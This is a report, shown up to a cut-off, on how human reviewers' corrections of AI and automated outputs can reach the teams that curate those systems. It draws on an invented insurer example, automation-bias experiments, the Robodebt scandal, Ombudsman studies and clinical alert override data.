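# Feedback loops from human reviewers to the teams that curate AI models

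## Who reviews, who curates, and what a feedback loop joins

In human review of AI, a person checks what an AI system produces, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. Hospitals, banks, employers and welfare agencies all use it. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, or a credit officer checks a proposed refusal. The European Union's AI Act requires human review for some systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The article contains no rule on who else should learn of the correction, and the Act covers monitoring and reporting in other chapters.

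In this report, curators are the people who select and change an AI system's training data, labels, prompts, rules, thresholds and test sets. They may be data scientists, prompt engineers, product managers or policy analysts, and they often work in a different department or company from the reviewers. What reviewers learn from wrong outputs is useful to them. In a feedback loop, reviewers send their judgements to the curators, the curators decide what to do about them, and the reviewers learn the result.

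### One refused claim

A hypothetical insurer puts 10,000 claims decisions a month through an AI system, and a person checks every one. A householder claims for a floor ruined by a pipe that dripped behind a wall for two weeks. The system looks up the policy wording, compares it with the claim, and shows the reviewer "refuse: gradual leakage". The reviewer happens to know that the insurer rewrote this clause in the spring and now covers slow leaks that the householder could not have seen. She changes the decision to "pay", types "hidden leak, covered", and opens the next file.

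The householder gets the money, so the review has worked for this claim, but the model hasn't changed. Its behaviour depends on its parameters (the numbers set during training) and on the text it receives with each case. The reviewer's click changed a field in the claims database, but it didn't change the parameters or remove the old policy wording from the folder that the system searches. The system will probably refuse the next claim for a hidden leak too, and whether that householder gets any money will depend on who reviews the claim and how closely they look. Some products do retrain on their users' corrections, but only because somebody built a process for doing so and decided which corrections to trust.

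She replaced the refusal, which is an override. Rejecting an output without replacing it is also an override. A finding is a reviewer's recorded judgement that a particular output was wrong, together with the evidence for it. Her override is not yet a finding because "hidden leak, covered" omits the most important evidence, that the system worked from a superseded clause. If she had left the refusal alone, it would have been an accepted output, whether or not it was right. All the refusals that come from the old clause form an error class, a group of errors that share a cause and that curators can repair together.

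Reviewers accept some wrong outputs because of automation bias, which the European Commission's text of Article 14 describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on what a system produces. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions and were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

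The insurer in the example bought its system from a software company. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer, and each has its own legal duties. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. It defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private non-professional use. An insurer that built such a system for its own staff would be both provider and deployer.

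### What curators can change

Curators may work for the provider or the insurer. The provider's staff usually control the training data and the model, while the insurer's staff may well control the prompts, the cut-off scores and the documents the system searches. These parts differ considerably in what they do and how much work they take to change.

| Part of the system | What it does | A possible change after the refused claim |
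| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Past cases from which the model picks up patterns | Add hidden-leak claims from after the spring |
| Labels | The answers attached to those cases | Change "refuse" to "pay" where the new clause applies |
| Prompts | Standing instructions that go to a language model with every case | Tell the model to check the date of the wording it cites |
| Retrieved documents | Texts that the system looks up and reads alongside the case | Replace the old policy wording with the current one |
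| Rules | Fixed instructions in ordinary software, outside the model | Send every leak claim to a senior reviewer |
| Thresholds | Scores at which the system proposes one outcome and not another | Demand a higher score before it proposes a refusal |
| Test sets | Stored cases with known answers, for trying out each new version | Add this claim, with "pay" as the right answer |

Replacing the document removes the cause of this error. Retraining would be an expensive mistake because the model correctly read a clause that was out of date. A higher threshold might hide the problem for a while, but it would misroute other claims. Adding the claim to the test set won't fix the error, but it will show whether the error has come back.

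In some organisations, the reviewers and curators overlap. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with eight AI specialists and the diaries of two engineers at a company developing a customer-support chatbot. The first prototype took its information from the company's bilingual manuals, and its answers often differed from how support staff solved problems. The team rebuilt the system around human-written procedures and added a web interface where support staff, who saw the chatbot's errors, could update topics, log unresolved queries and track gaps in coverage.

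According to Suksakul and colleagues, standard engineering guidance on running machine-learning systems treats people as operators, reviewers or approvers, and does not systematically specify how subject-matter experts should submit corrections. A feedback loop has to fill this gap, though their study covered only one chatbot and eight interviews and cannot show how common the gap is in practice.

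### The six steps

For the refused claim, a complete loop would run like this.

1. **Record.** The reviewer notes what the output was, what it should have been, and the evidence: the clause that the system cited and the date of the wording now in force.
2. **Group.** Somebody puts the finding next to others like it, and a dozen more overrides on hidden leaks turn up from the same month.
3. **Diagnose.** Curators look for the shared cause and find the superseded document in the search folder.
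4. **Decide.** A named owner chooses whether to repair the fault, limit the system's use, accept the risk or reject the finding, and writes down why. The recorded decision is the finding's disposition.
5. **Change.** Curators replace the document, run the stored test cases again, and release the new version.
6. **Report back.** The reviewer hears what the curators found and what they did about it.

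The sixth step is still necessary when the owner rejects a finding, because a reviewer who has misread the policy will otherwise keep overriding correct refusals.

The nearest published parallel is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person halts, modifies or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people retrain, recalibrate or redesign the system, or change the task and the organisation around it. Overseers at both levels monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. A real-time overseer who detects a risk they cannot deal with themselves can flag it to the systemic level.

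In their hospital example, which covers the whole sequence, a radiologist notices a wrong output, judges it a danger to the patient, and changes the report. A clinical safety officer reviews the emerging pattern across patients, and a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups. The clinical lead then suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. None of the four stages returns the result to the radiologist, although Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help overseers interpret what they see. They also tried the framework as a documentation template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. Testing it usefully revealed unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether hospitals or employers that fill in the template have fewer errors afterwards.

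### Two other practices with similar names

"Feedback loop" can also describe an unwanted process. In a passage on bias and discrimination, a recital of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses the phrase for situations where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". If the insurer trains its next model on last year's decisions, every wrongful refusal that a reviewer let through enters the data as a correct refusal. The new model then proposes more wrongful refusals, and the following year's data contain even more. Nobody has judged any of these outputs wrong, so there is no finding to act on.

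The harmful loop can run through the same channel as the useful one. If an office automatically retrains a model on its review log, the training data includes the reviewers' overrides and also every error they missed. The log doesn't show whether a reviewer checked an output carefully or approved it with little scrutiny.

Preference labelling is a routine part of training many language models. A rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the developer uses many such choices to adjust the model. The training team picks the batch, no claimant or patient is waiting on the answer, and the rater's choice goes straight to people who asked for it. A claims reviewer, by contrast, finds an error in the course of other work, often one that nobody was looking for, and has to report it to people who may not be expecting it. Suksakul and colleagues make a similar distinction.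 They accept that human input is effective in narrow settings such as labelling and the alignment work that follows initial training, but find roles and decision authority much less settled in the development of AI applications inside organisations.

### Correcting an error and changing what produced it

The organisational theorist Argyris (1982) used a thermostat to explain this difference in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*. A thermostat that turns the heat on or off to keep a room at 68 degrees corrects each departure from its setting, which Argyris called single-loop learning. If it could also evaluate whether 68 was the right setting, that would be double-loop learning.

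Both the override and the curators' repair are single-loop learning by Argyris's standard. He classed quality-control systems, and even audits of those systems, as technology for single-loop learning because they keep the work within policies that nobody is questioning. Replacing the old policy document is single-loop because the insurer still wants what it wanted before. Double-loop learning would begin if the office asked whether a model should propose refusals at all, or whether the reviewers' hourly quota leaves them time to check anything. The repair still differs from the override in that it changes what produced the error, but a loop can complete all six steps on every finding and still serve a bad policy.

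Argyris also thought that organisations tend to suppress the larger questions, particularly when an honest answer would get a person or department into trouble. At a newspaper he advised, senior managers were rivals and insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would ease the rivalry. A year after both were in place, some errors had gone, but the harder ones remained in the new system and were more difficult to see. This is one consultant's account of one client, but it suggests some caution about treating a new findings database as the cure.

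His article also gives a reason why reviewers' knowledge so often stays with them. Information close to the work is concrete and tied to a single case, which makes it hard to compare or add up. Senior managers need comparable figures, which leave out the process behind the result. In the claims office, the reviewer knows that a clause changed in the spring, but her manager's dashboard shows only that there were 280 overrides this month. Recording and grouping findings have to connect the reviewer's knowledge to the manager's figures.

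### Accountability

Nothing described so far obliges anyone to act on a finding. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on European public bodies, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. This definition is narrow enough to test whether anyone is obliged to act on a reviewer's finding.

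For Bovens, the consequences must be possible but need not follow every time. This possibility separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He chose "consequences" over "sanctions" to include bodies such as ombudsmen, many of whom cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. Openness alone does not meet his definition, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

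In the claims office, a dashboard of open findings that anyone can view provides transparency. There is accountability when the head of the curating team must explain to the claims director each month why the hidden-leak finding is still open, answer questions about it, and risk losing control of the next release. Reporting back to the reviewer gives her an explanation and a chance to ask about it, but it does not make the curators accountable, because she usually has no standing to judge them and they face no consequences if she is dissatisfied. An organisation can therefore have a working feedback loop that nobody is accountable for.

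Responsibility for a wrong refusal can be hard to assign, because whoever maintains the policy folder, whoever wrote the prompt, and the provider may all be involved. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The reviewer is the easiest to blame, and the EDPS warns against using overseers as "convenient scapegoats" when the procedures and tools around them were at fault.

Bovens's most relevant yardstick here for judging an accountability arrangement is whether it gives people enough feedback, and the right incentives, to reflect on and improve what they do. A monthly meeting that penalised curators for every open finding might do badly on that test, because the quickest way to have fewer open findings is to make them harder to record.

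## Why correcting only the individual case is a weak safeguard

The reviewer in the invented insurer's claims office corrected one refusal but left its cause in place. How much that matters depends on how often the cause produces another error, how many of those errors reviewers catch, and how long it takes anyone to remove the cause. In a real case, the Australian welfare scheme Robodebt, an outside tribunal corrected the same kind of error one person at a time for years.

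### A year in the claims office

Of the 10,000 decisions that the insurer's reviewers check each month, 400 are wrong. The reviewers correct 280 of these, so their catch rate (the share of wrong outputs under review that they notice and correct) is 70%. The other 120 reach householders. If nobody fixes the cause of the errors, the same number will get through every month, or 1,440 a year. Even careful reviewers could keep the same standard for a decade and miss as many errors in the tenth year as in the first.

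Suppose instead that curators study the overrides from the first two months, find that one large class of error caused them, and release a repair that halves all errors from month 3. Householders then receive 120 wrong decisions a month for two months and 60 a month for the next ten, a total of 840. That is 600 fewer than without the repair, and from month 3 reviewers have 140 fewer to correct each month.

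This assumes that reviewers stay as alert with 200 errors a month as they were with 400, but they may become less alert. If their catch rate drops to 60% after the repair, they miss 80 errors a month and the year's total is 1,040, which cancels a third of the gain. The gain disappears only if the catch rate falls to 40%, when 120 errors a month get through again. More generally, if reviewers start with a catch rate c (here 0.7) and a repair removes a share s of the errors (here 0.5), the repair still helps as long as the new catch rate stays above 1 − (1 − c)/(1 − s).

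Full review is expensive, so the insurer might have people check a random 10% of decisions and send the rest out unreviewed. The reviewers would then see about 40 of the 400 errors each month and correct 28. The other 372 would go uncorrected, or 4,464 in a year. The same repair would reduce the yearly total to 2,604.

| Invented scenario | Missed each month, months 1–2 | Missed each month, months 3–12 | Missed in the year |
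| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full review, no repair | 120 | 120 | 1,440 |
| Full review, repair, catch rate stays at 70% | 120 | 60 | 840 |
| Full review, repair, catch rate falls to 60% | 120 | 80 | 1,040 |
| Full review, repair, catch rate falls to 40% | 120 | 120 | 1,440 |
| 10% sample, no repair | 372 | 372 | 4,464 |
| 10% sample, repair, catch rate stays at 70% | 372 | 186 | 2,604 |

Without a repair, the reviewers in the sampled office stop only 336 wrong decisions a year. A repair based on their findings keeps another 1,860 from getting through. What the reviewers catch afterwards hardly affects the total, which would be 2,744 even if they caught nothing from month 3. Sampled review is therefore more useful for showing what to repair than for stopping individual wrong decisions, and an office that ignores the findings wastes most of the review's value.

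The information must be good enough to act on. A type of error that accounts for half of all errors would produce about 14 of the 28 overrides each month, and anyone who compared them would probably notice the pattern. A type that accounts for one error in twenty would produce one or two a month, which could look like chance for a long time. These figures assume that reviewers catch every type of error equally often, which is unlikely.

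A real insurer would not know about the 120 either. Its log would contain 280 overrides and 9,720 accepted outputs, but would not show which accepted outputs were wrong. To estimate the catch rate, somebody would have to recheck a random sample of the accepted outputs (an audit sample).

### How watchful reviewers stay

There is good laboratory evidence that people overlook rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, because they gave up each search sooner.

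The miss rate rose by 23 percentage points as the share of pictures containing the target fell from one in two to one in a hundred. That is between five and six halvings, or roughly four points per halving. The insurer's repair halves the error rate once, from 4% to 2%, so on this crude reading a ten-point fall in the catch rate is pessimistic and a thirty-point fall is far-fetched. But finding a hammer in a picture differs from comparing a claim with a policy, so the experiment is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

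Automation bias is a separate problem, because it affects reviewers even when errors are common. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the experiment that the EDPS cites, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Each scan came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

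Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors whose recommendations were all sound.

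Both experiments used far more wrong suggestions than the insurer's 4%, and neither put a patient at risk, so their numbers don't transfer directly to an office or a ward. But they suggest that 70% is an optimistic catch rate. If the insurer's reviewers caught only 45% of errors, 2,640 would get through in a year without a repair and 1,540 with it. The repair would stop 1,100 errors from getting through, compared with 600 at the 70% catch rate, so it helps more when reviewers catch less. None of these researchers followed reviewers through an actual repair, and how much less watchful reviewers become afterwards is still a guess.

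### Robodebt

Under Robodebt, the Australian government raised debts against people it believed it had overpaid. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015, and the government stopped raising debts on its central method alone in November 2019. That method used a fixed formula to compare two sets of figures, with no trained model. People who were billed could appeal to an outside tribunal, whose members reviewed their cases, whereas the insurer's reviewers are employees at a screen. Robodebt is therefore only an analogy for reviewing AI, but a close one here, because reviewers with full power to change an outcome kept overriding the same error while the formula stayed in use.

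The formula was income averaging, which Kyrou (2024), an Australian judge, describes in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Many welfare recipients with part-time or casual jobs had to report what they earned each fortnight, because it could affect their payment. The scheme took the income that an employer had reported to the tax office for a longer period, spread it evenly over the fortnights in that period, and compared the result with what the recipient had declared. If the difference suggested an overpayment, the recipient had to explain it. If they didn't answer, or their explanation didn't satisfy the department, the department raised a debt and added a 10% recovery fee.

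A hypothetical student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and then claims a benefit, truthfully declaring no income. If the employer's record covers the whole year, averaging spreads the $13,000 over 26 fortnights at $500 each. The student then appears to have hidden $500 a fortnight for the whole time on the benefit.

Averaging works only for people whose income hardly varies. In *Australian Social Services Scandals*, Carney (2026) reports that fewer than one in ten of the department's clients were in that group, according to its own data. A summary of the Royal Commission's findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a test that officials ran in 2014, before the scheme began. Just over 95% of the debts they calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. That figure includes differences of any size, so it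 doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

Under the previous system, compliance officers checked the most likely cases by hand and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Robodebt dropped this check. According to Carney, debts rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week at the peak, and the scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

#### What the tribunal decided

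Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace a government decision with its own. First-tier hearings were private, with only the recipient present, and the tribunal did not publish the results. Either side could then ask for a second hearing, which the department had to attend, and the tribunal usually published the outcome.

Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal made 431 first-tier decisions in which it was not satisfied that the department had calculated the debt accurately, because the department had used averaging. In about 114 others, it accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. Roughly four in five of these decisions therefore went against the department's method, though the tribunal called the debts unlawful in only some of the 431. Kyrou takes both counts from the Royal Commission's report, and The Canberra Times' *Like reading your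 own obituary* gives the same numbers in its coverage of the report.

Carney, then a tribunal member, made one of these rulings in March 2017. He ordered the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions skipped two of the questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney set the debt aside and held that the method was unlawful. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, and did not mention it to the tribunal in later cases.

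AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), published on a public-law blog while the scheme was still running, acknowledges that the tribunal generally served people with the stamina to appeal, but finds that it did not influence how the department treated everyone else. Carney calculates that only one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, though the Commission's count of 545 decisions would make it nearer one in 1,500. Very few debts were reviewed on either figure, but 431 rulings that pointed to the same formula should have been more than enough for the department to recognise the problem.

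#### Where the findings went

The department's lawyers read first-tier decisions and concluded that the adverse rulings contained no error of law that would justify a challenge. The department never took one to a second hearing, but it kept using averaging in other cases on the basis that some tribunal members accepted the method. Kyrou quotes a May 2018 recommendation against challenging one ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

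Elizabeth Bundy ran internal reviews at the Department of Human Services, which operated the robodebt scheme. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that she admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable. The Goulburn Post reports that she conceded that, in hindsight, the department had relied on "a flawed assumption", and agreed that it would have had to appeal the tribunal's decisions if it disagreed with them.

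Her evidence concerns one manager, but the Commission found "no system or policy in place" at either department involved, Human Services or Social Services, for systematically reviewing tribunal decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reproduces this finding. Nobody was responsible for tracking the legal principles that emerged from these decisions, working out how those principles could improve later ones, or taking important cases to senior officials. The departments did not generally share information about the rulings either. The Commission thought that a system for reviewing decisions could have resolved the legal and policy questions, and would at least have made decisions better and more consistent.

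A complete feedback loop has six steps. The tribunal recorded its findings with reasons, but nobody grouped them, and lawyers diagnosed each case separately. Nobody was responsible for deciding what to do about the formula, so the remaining steps never began.

#### Resistance as well as a missing route

This was worse than a filing problem. In December 2014, in-house lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. According to the summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, officials removed explicit references to averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet. A law firm's advice on the scheme reached the Department of Social Services in 2018 and stayed in draft. In March 2019, the secretary of Human Services pressured the Ombudsman, who then dropped a section on legality from a report. The Commission found that the secretary had misled him about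 how settled the law was.

Some officials, then, already had the information that a feedback loop would have carried, and they acted to contain it. The lack of a feedback loop still mattered because it limited who else knew. Kyrou reports that the Commission found nobody had told the department's secretary about the adverse tribunal decisions, although the secretary had a legal duty to take relevant ones into account. Giving the secretary a list of 431 rulings would not have guaranteed a different outcome, but the secretary could not then have claimed to be unaware of them.

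Pressure eventually came from outside, when two recipients sued in the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, gave an opinion that September, and in November the minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. The court was a forum by Bovens's definition because it could question the department and impose consequences. The first-tier tribunal could do this for only one debt at a time and could not make the department explain the formula in public.

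The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends systems for identifying significant tribunal decisions and bringing them to senior officials, including the secretary of Social Services. It also recommends better ways for frontline staff to send feedback and for managers to review and respond to it. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists the staff feedback recommendation as implemented, but this is the government's own assessment, and it doesn't measure how often staff feedback has changed anything.

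#### What changed afterwards

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications, and its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems its cases reveal. It can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou expects that the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017 if these rules had been in force.

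Carney is less confident. He thinks individual appeals now work well, but that the tribunal will notice a systemic error only if enough people appeal against it. His example is the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers for failing to meet their obligations. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that the system had never been reprogrammed after a change in the law made certain mandatory penalties discretionary. In one quarter, 194,670 people had their payments suspended, but the tribunal can't review suspensions, so appeals can't reveal errors in them.

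A dispute over how to divide earnings between two payment periods went differently from Robodebt. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on the method that the Department of Social Services used for recalculating old debts. In October the department publicly rejected the finding and said it would follow its own reading of the law, so anyone affected could see what it had decided and why. The dispute reached the Full Federal Court, which confirmed that the earlier practice was illegal but found that a 2020 amendment had validated it from then on. An appeal to the High Court was still open when Carney's lecture went to print. The department's open rejection led to a legal test within about a year, while the silent rejection in Robodebt had avoided one for much longer.

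### What four agencies learned from being overruled

The Ombudsman's December 2024 study looked at how agencies handle tribunal outcomes in ordinary times, so it helps show whether Robodebt was an exceptional failure by unusually defensive officials. It covered Comcare, which administers workers' compensation for the federal government, the Department of Home Affairs, the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), and Services Australia, which delivers welfare payments. These four agencies accounted for about 96% of applications to the tribunal over eleven months in 2023 and 2024. Investigators examined the agencies' documents and held 14 interviews, mostly with operational staff and none with applicants.

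Only Comcare tracked and reported all the basic measures in a consistent, centrally managed way:

- the number of active cases and the median time to finish one
- the rates at which the tribunal overturned its decisions, and at which cases settled or applicants withdrew
- summaries of significant cases, and the cases that Comcare itself was appealing

The other three agencies tracked some of these, or had the means to track them but did not report them consistently across the agency. At Home Affairs, some teams analysed tribunal decisions and changed their practice, while others rarely saw the decisions because everything went through the litigation branch. Services Australia built a keyword system in 2023 for sorting outcomes, and its managers met regularly to discuss significant cases. The Ombudsman couldn't tell from the records whether these discussions affected the staff who made the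 original decisions.

Comcare also had a nearly complete feedback loop. After each ruling, staff met to discuss what it meant for the case and for the scheme. They entered lessons in a register that went to the litigation and policy teams, and a committee received monthly reports. Comcare credits its strategy with cutting open tribunal cases from 805 at the end of 2019 to 397 in mid-2023.

That fall is encouraging but hard to interpret. Comcare's targets were to finish cases within 12 months and to win them, and an agency can shrink its backlog by settling faster without improving its initial decisions. Comcare is also small, with 3% of the tribunal's incoming cases compared with 63% for Home Affairs, and the Ombudsman thought that its size and narrow focus made change easier. The study doesn't give before-and-after rates of errors in initial decisions for any of the four agencies, so the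 benefit of Comcare's feedback loop to claimants remains unmeasured.

None of the agencies, not even Comcare, put much effort into analysing settled cases, although about 75% of Comcare's tribunal cases and about 74% of the NDIA's planning cases ended in a settlement. A settlement changes the result for the applicant without a ruling that explains what the agency got wrong, so the reason is lost unless the agency's own staff write down why they settled. The claims reviewer's three-word note also left out the reason.

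The missing reasons would have been useful because settlements can have several causes. The NDIA told the Ombudsman that applicants often supply new evidence once a case is under way, so the first decision may have been reasonable given what the agency knew. The Ombudsman pointed out that the same pattern could come from poor first decisions, weak internal reviews, or a failure to tell people what evidence to send, each of which would need a different fix. Similarly, the Ombudsman could not establish why up to 81% of Services Australia's welfare cases settled at second review.

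### What correcting the case does achieve

Ordinary review is valuable even without a feedback loop, because catching an error prevents harm. With full review and no repair, the invented insurer's reviewers correct 3,360 wrong decisions a year. The repair keeps another 600 from getting through. A manager who could keep only review or the feedback loop should keep review.

In the example, if reviewers check less than about 42% of the output, a repair prevents more wrong decisions over the year than they intercept. At 10%, it prevents more than five times as many. The share in Robodebt was far lower still, because almost nobody who received a debt notice reached the tribunal. The claim that review without a feedback loop is a weak safeguard is therefore strongest for sampling and appeals. Where competent people check every decision before it takes effect, review protects most of the people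 affected but does not reduce future errors. That may be enough for a system that the organisation is about to retire.

A reviewer can also help sooner than a change to the model can. The householder with the ruined floor needs the money now, and fixing the model in month 3 will not help with a claim that the insurer refused in month 1. When the harm is hard to reverse, as with a missed tumour, a better model next quarter comes too late for the person whose case is under review.

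Review can also matter to people in ways that error counts don't measure. The Ombudsman's study draws on an NDIA trial in which independent experts reviewed disputed disability plans. Participants wanted more chance to discuss their needs, and those who felt heard and received clear reasons were more likely to accept a decision, even if it didn't give them all the support they had asked for. Repairing a dataset can't replace being heard and given clear reasons, but plenty of human review doesn't offer this either. The claims reviewer, for example, never speaks to the householder, who may not know there is a reviewer.

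An agency can learn from the appeal process itself. At Home Affairs, a fair number of citizenship applicants withdrew their appeals after officials explained the refusal in more detail at a preliminary meeting. The Ombudsman suggested considering whether everyone who receives an unfavourable decision should get that fuller explanation at the start. That would also help people who never appeal.

Some errors have no common cause, which is the hardest objection to answer in general. The NDIA argued that each disability plan combines many supports, which people dispute in different ways, so it can learn little from one ruling about the next case. The Ombudsman accepted that most of these appeals depend on their own facts. The insurer will have such errors too, for example over an illegible invoice or a leak that two honest surveyors would date differently. The assumption that one repair removes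 half of all errors is optimistic for an office with many errors of this kind.

If a repair removed only a tenth of the errors, full review would miss 1,320 in the year instead of 1,440, and preventing those 120 might well not justify the work of diagnosis. With a 10% sample, the same repair would reduce missed errors by 372, slightly more than the 336 that reviewers catch in a year without it. An organisation can't tell how much a repair would help until somebody has compared the cases. The NDIA may be right that its disputes have little in common, but it had not analysed the three-quarters of planning cases that it settled.

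## Getting usable findings from reviewers

Curators can compare cases only if reviewers record enough about them. The invented insurer's reviewer typed only "hidden leak, covered". A curator who reads her note a month later can see that she disagreed with the refusal, but not that the system had used the old policy wording, which is the fact needed for the repair. Whether she records that fact depends partly on the form, and partly on whether she has time to fill it in and reason to think someone will read it.

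### What to record

A curator has to reconstruct what the system did, understand the reviewer's objection, and judge how urgent the problem is. Here are two ways a reviewer might record the same refusal, with invented details.

| Field | Bad record | Good record | Who fills it in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Claim number | Claim form, photographs and plumber's report, as they stood when the system read them | Software |
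| Output | "Refuse" | "Refuse: gradual leakage", with the clause cited and the document it came from | Software |
| System version | Blank | Versions of the model, prompt and document folder, with date and time | Software |
| Correction | "Pay" | "Pay" | Reviewer |
| Evidence | Blank | The wording in force since April covers slow leaks that the householder could not have seen; the plumber found the pipe behind a wall | Reviewer |
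| Reason | "Hidden leak, covered" | The system applied an out-of-date clause | Reviewer |
| Severity | Blank | High: the householder would have lost the whole payment | Reviewer |
| Confidence | Blank | Certain that the refusal was wrong, fairly sure that the old wording caused it | Reviewer |

The record needs a saved copy of the input because files change. If the householder sends another photograph the next day, a curator who opens the live claim will see evidence that the system never had. The record also needs the output, because a curator who runs the claim again might get "pay" and conclude that there was never a problem. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025), which describes a tool for assessing documents with language models, points out that the same prompt may not produce identical outputs. The tool therefore logs every run with its settings.

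Some faults also depend on when an output appears. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a hospital alert that fires when doctors start checking a new patient's medicines before the pharmacists have done their part. A curator who didn't know the time of the alert and the stage of the work could easily blame the rule's logic.

Severity should describe what would have happened to the householder if nobody had noticed the error. Otherwise reviewers may give the highest rating to whatever annoys them most often. Confidence covers two judgements: whether the decision is wrong, and what caused it. A reviewer can be certain that a refusal is wrong and have no idea why the system proposed it. If she has to name a cause on the form anyway, curators may spend days investigating a guess.

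Software can fill in the first three fields, and the reviewer has to enter her correction anyway to pay the claim. Of the four remaining fields, severity and confidence need only a click or two each.

### Menus, comments and marks on the output

A menu is the easiest way to collect and count reviewers' reasons, but its options have to separate one fault from another. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied a menu whose options did not. Between June 2015 and December 2017, prescribing software at two hospitals in Riyadh produced 4.4 million alerts about problems such as duplicate drugs, doses and allergies. The software used fixed rules, not a trained model. Doctors overrode 95.2% of the alerts, and each time they had to choose a reason from a menu and could then add free text.

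Doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of the overrides and "physician approved override", which records only that a doctor had overridden the alert, for another 43.3%. About four in five overrides therefore had no usable reason. Doctors typed an entry for only 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

Two assessors checked 307 of the overridden alerts against the patients' records and judged 79% of the doctors' overrides appropriate. They sampled similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicate-drug alerts made up about 80% of all overrides. Weighting the results by each type's share of all overrides raises the figure to roughly 87%, though some types had fewer than 20 cases in the sample.

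In one example from the study, a doctor who wanted to prescribe nine milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could set off several duplicate-drug alerts. A menu option such as "several tablets, one dose" would have let curators count these cases and change the rule. The vague options also hid dangerous overrides. For alerts about new drug allergies, the assessors thought that only 16 of 37 overrides were appropriate.

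A menu of reasons can also collect the wrong information. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), Samal, Chen and colleagues examined an alert that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 American primary care clinics. The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding it were plans to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart, or talk to the patient. These plans are sensible, but a curator can learn little from them about what was wrong with the alert.

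The 98 comments that doctors typed were more useful. Some doctors objected that another specialist was managing the patient's condition, and others said the patient had already reacted badly to the recommended drug. The alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the chart, and one doctor complained that they hadn't met the patient yet. Many of the 283 overrides marked "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" may have had the same cause, but that menu choice didn't show whether the alert was badly timed or the doctor was taking an ordinary precaution.

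#### What angry comments revealed

Free text takes longer to write, and somebody has to read it. The best evidence that it is worth the effort is *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018). A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, had noticed by chance that doctors were typing angry remarks when they overrode alerts. The comment box was there for audits, and most of the complaints doctors typed there had no intended reader.

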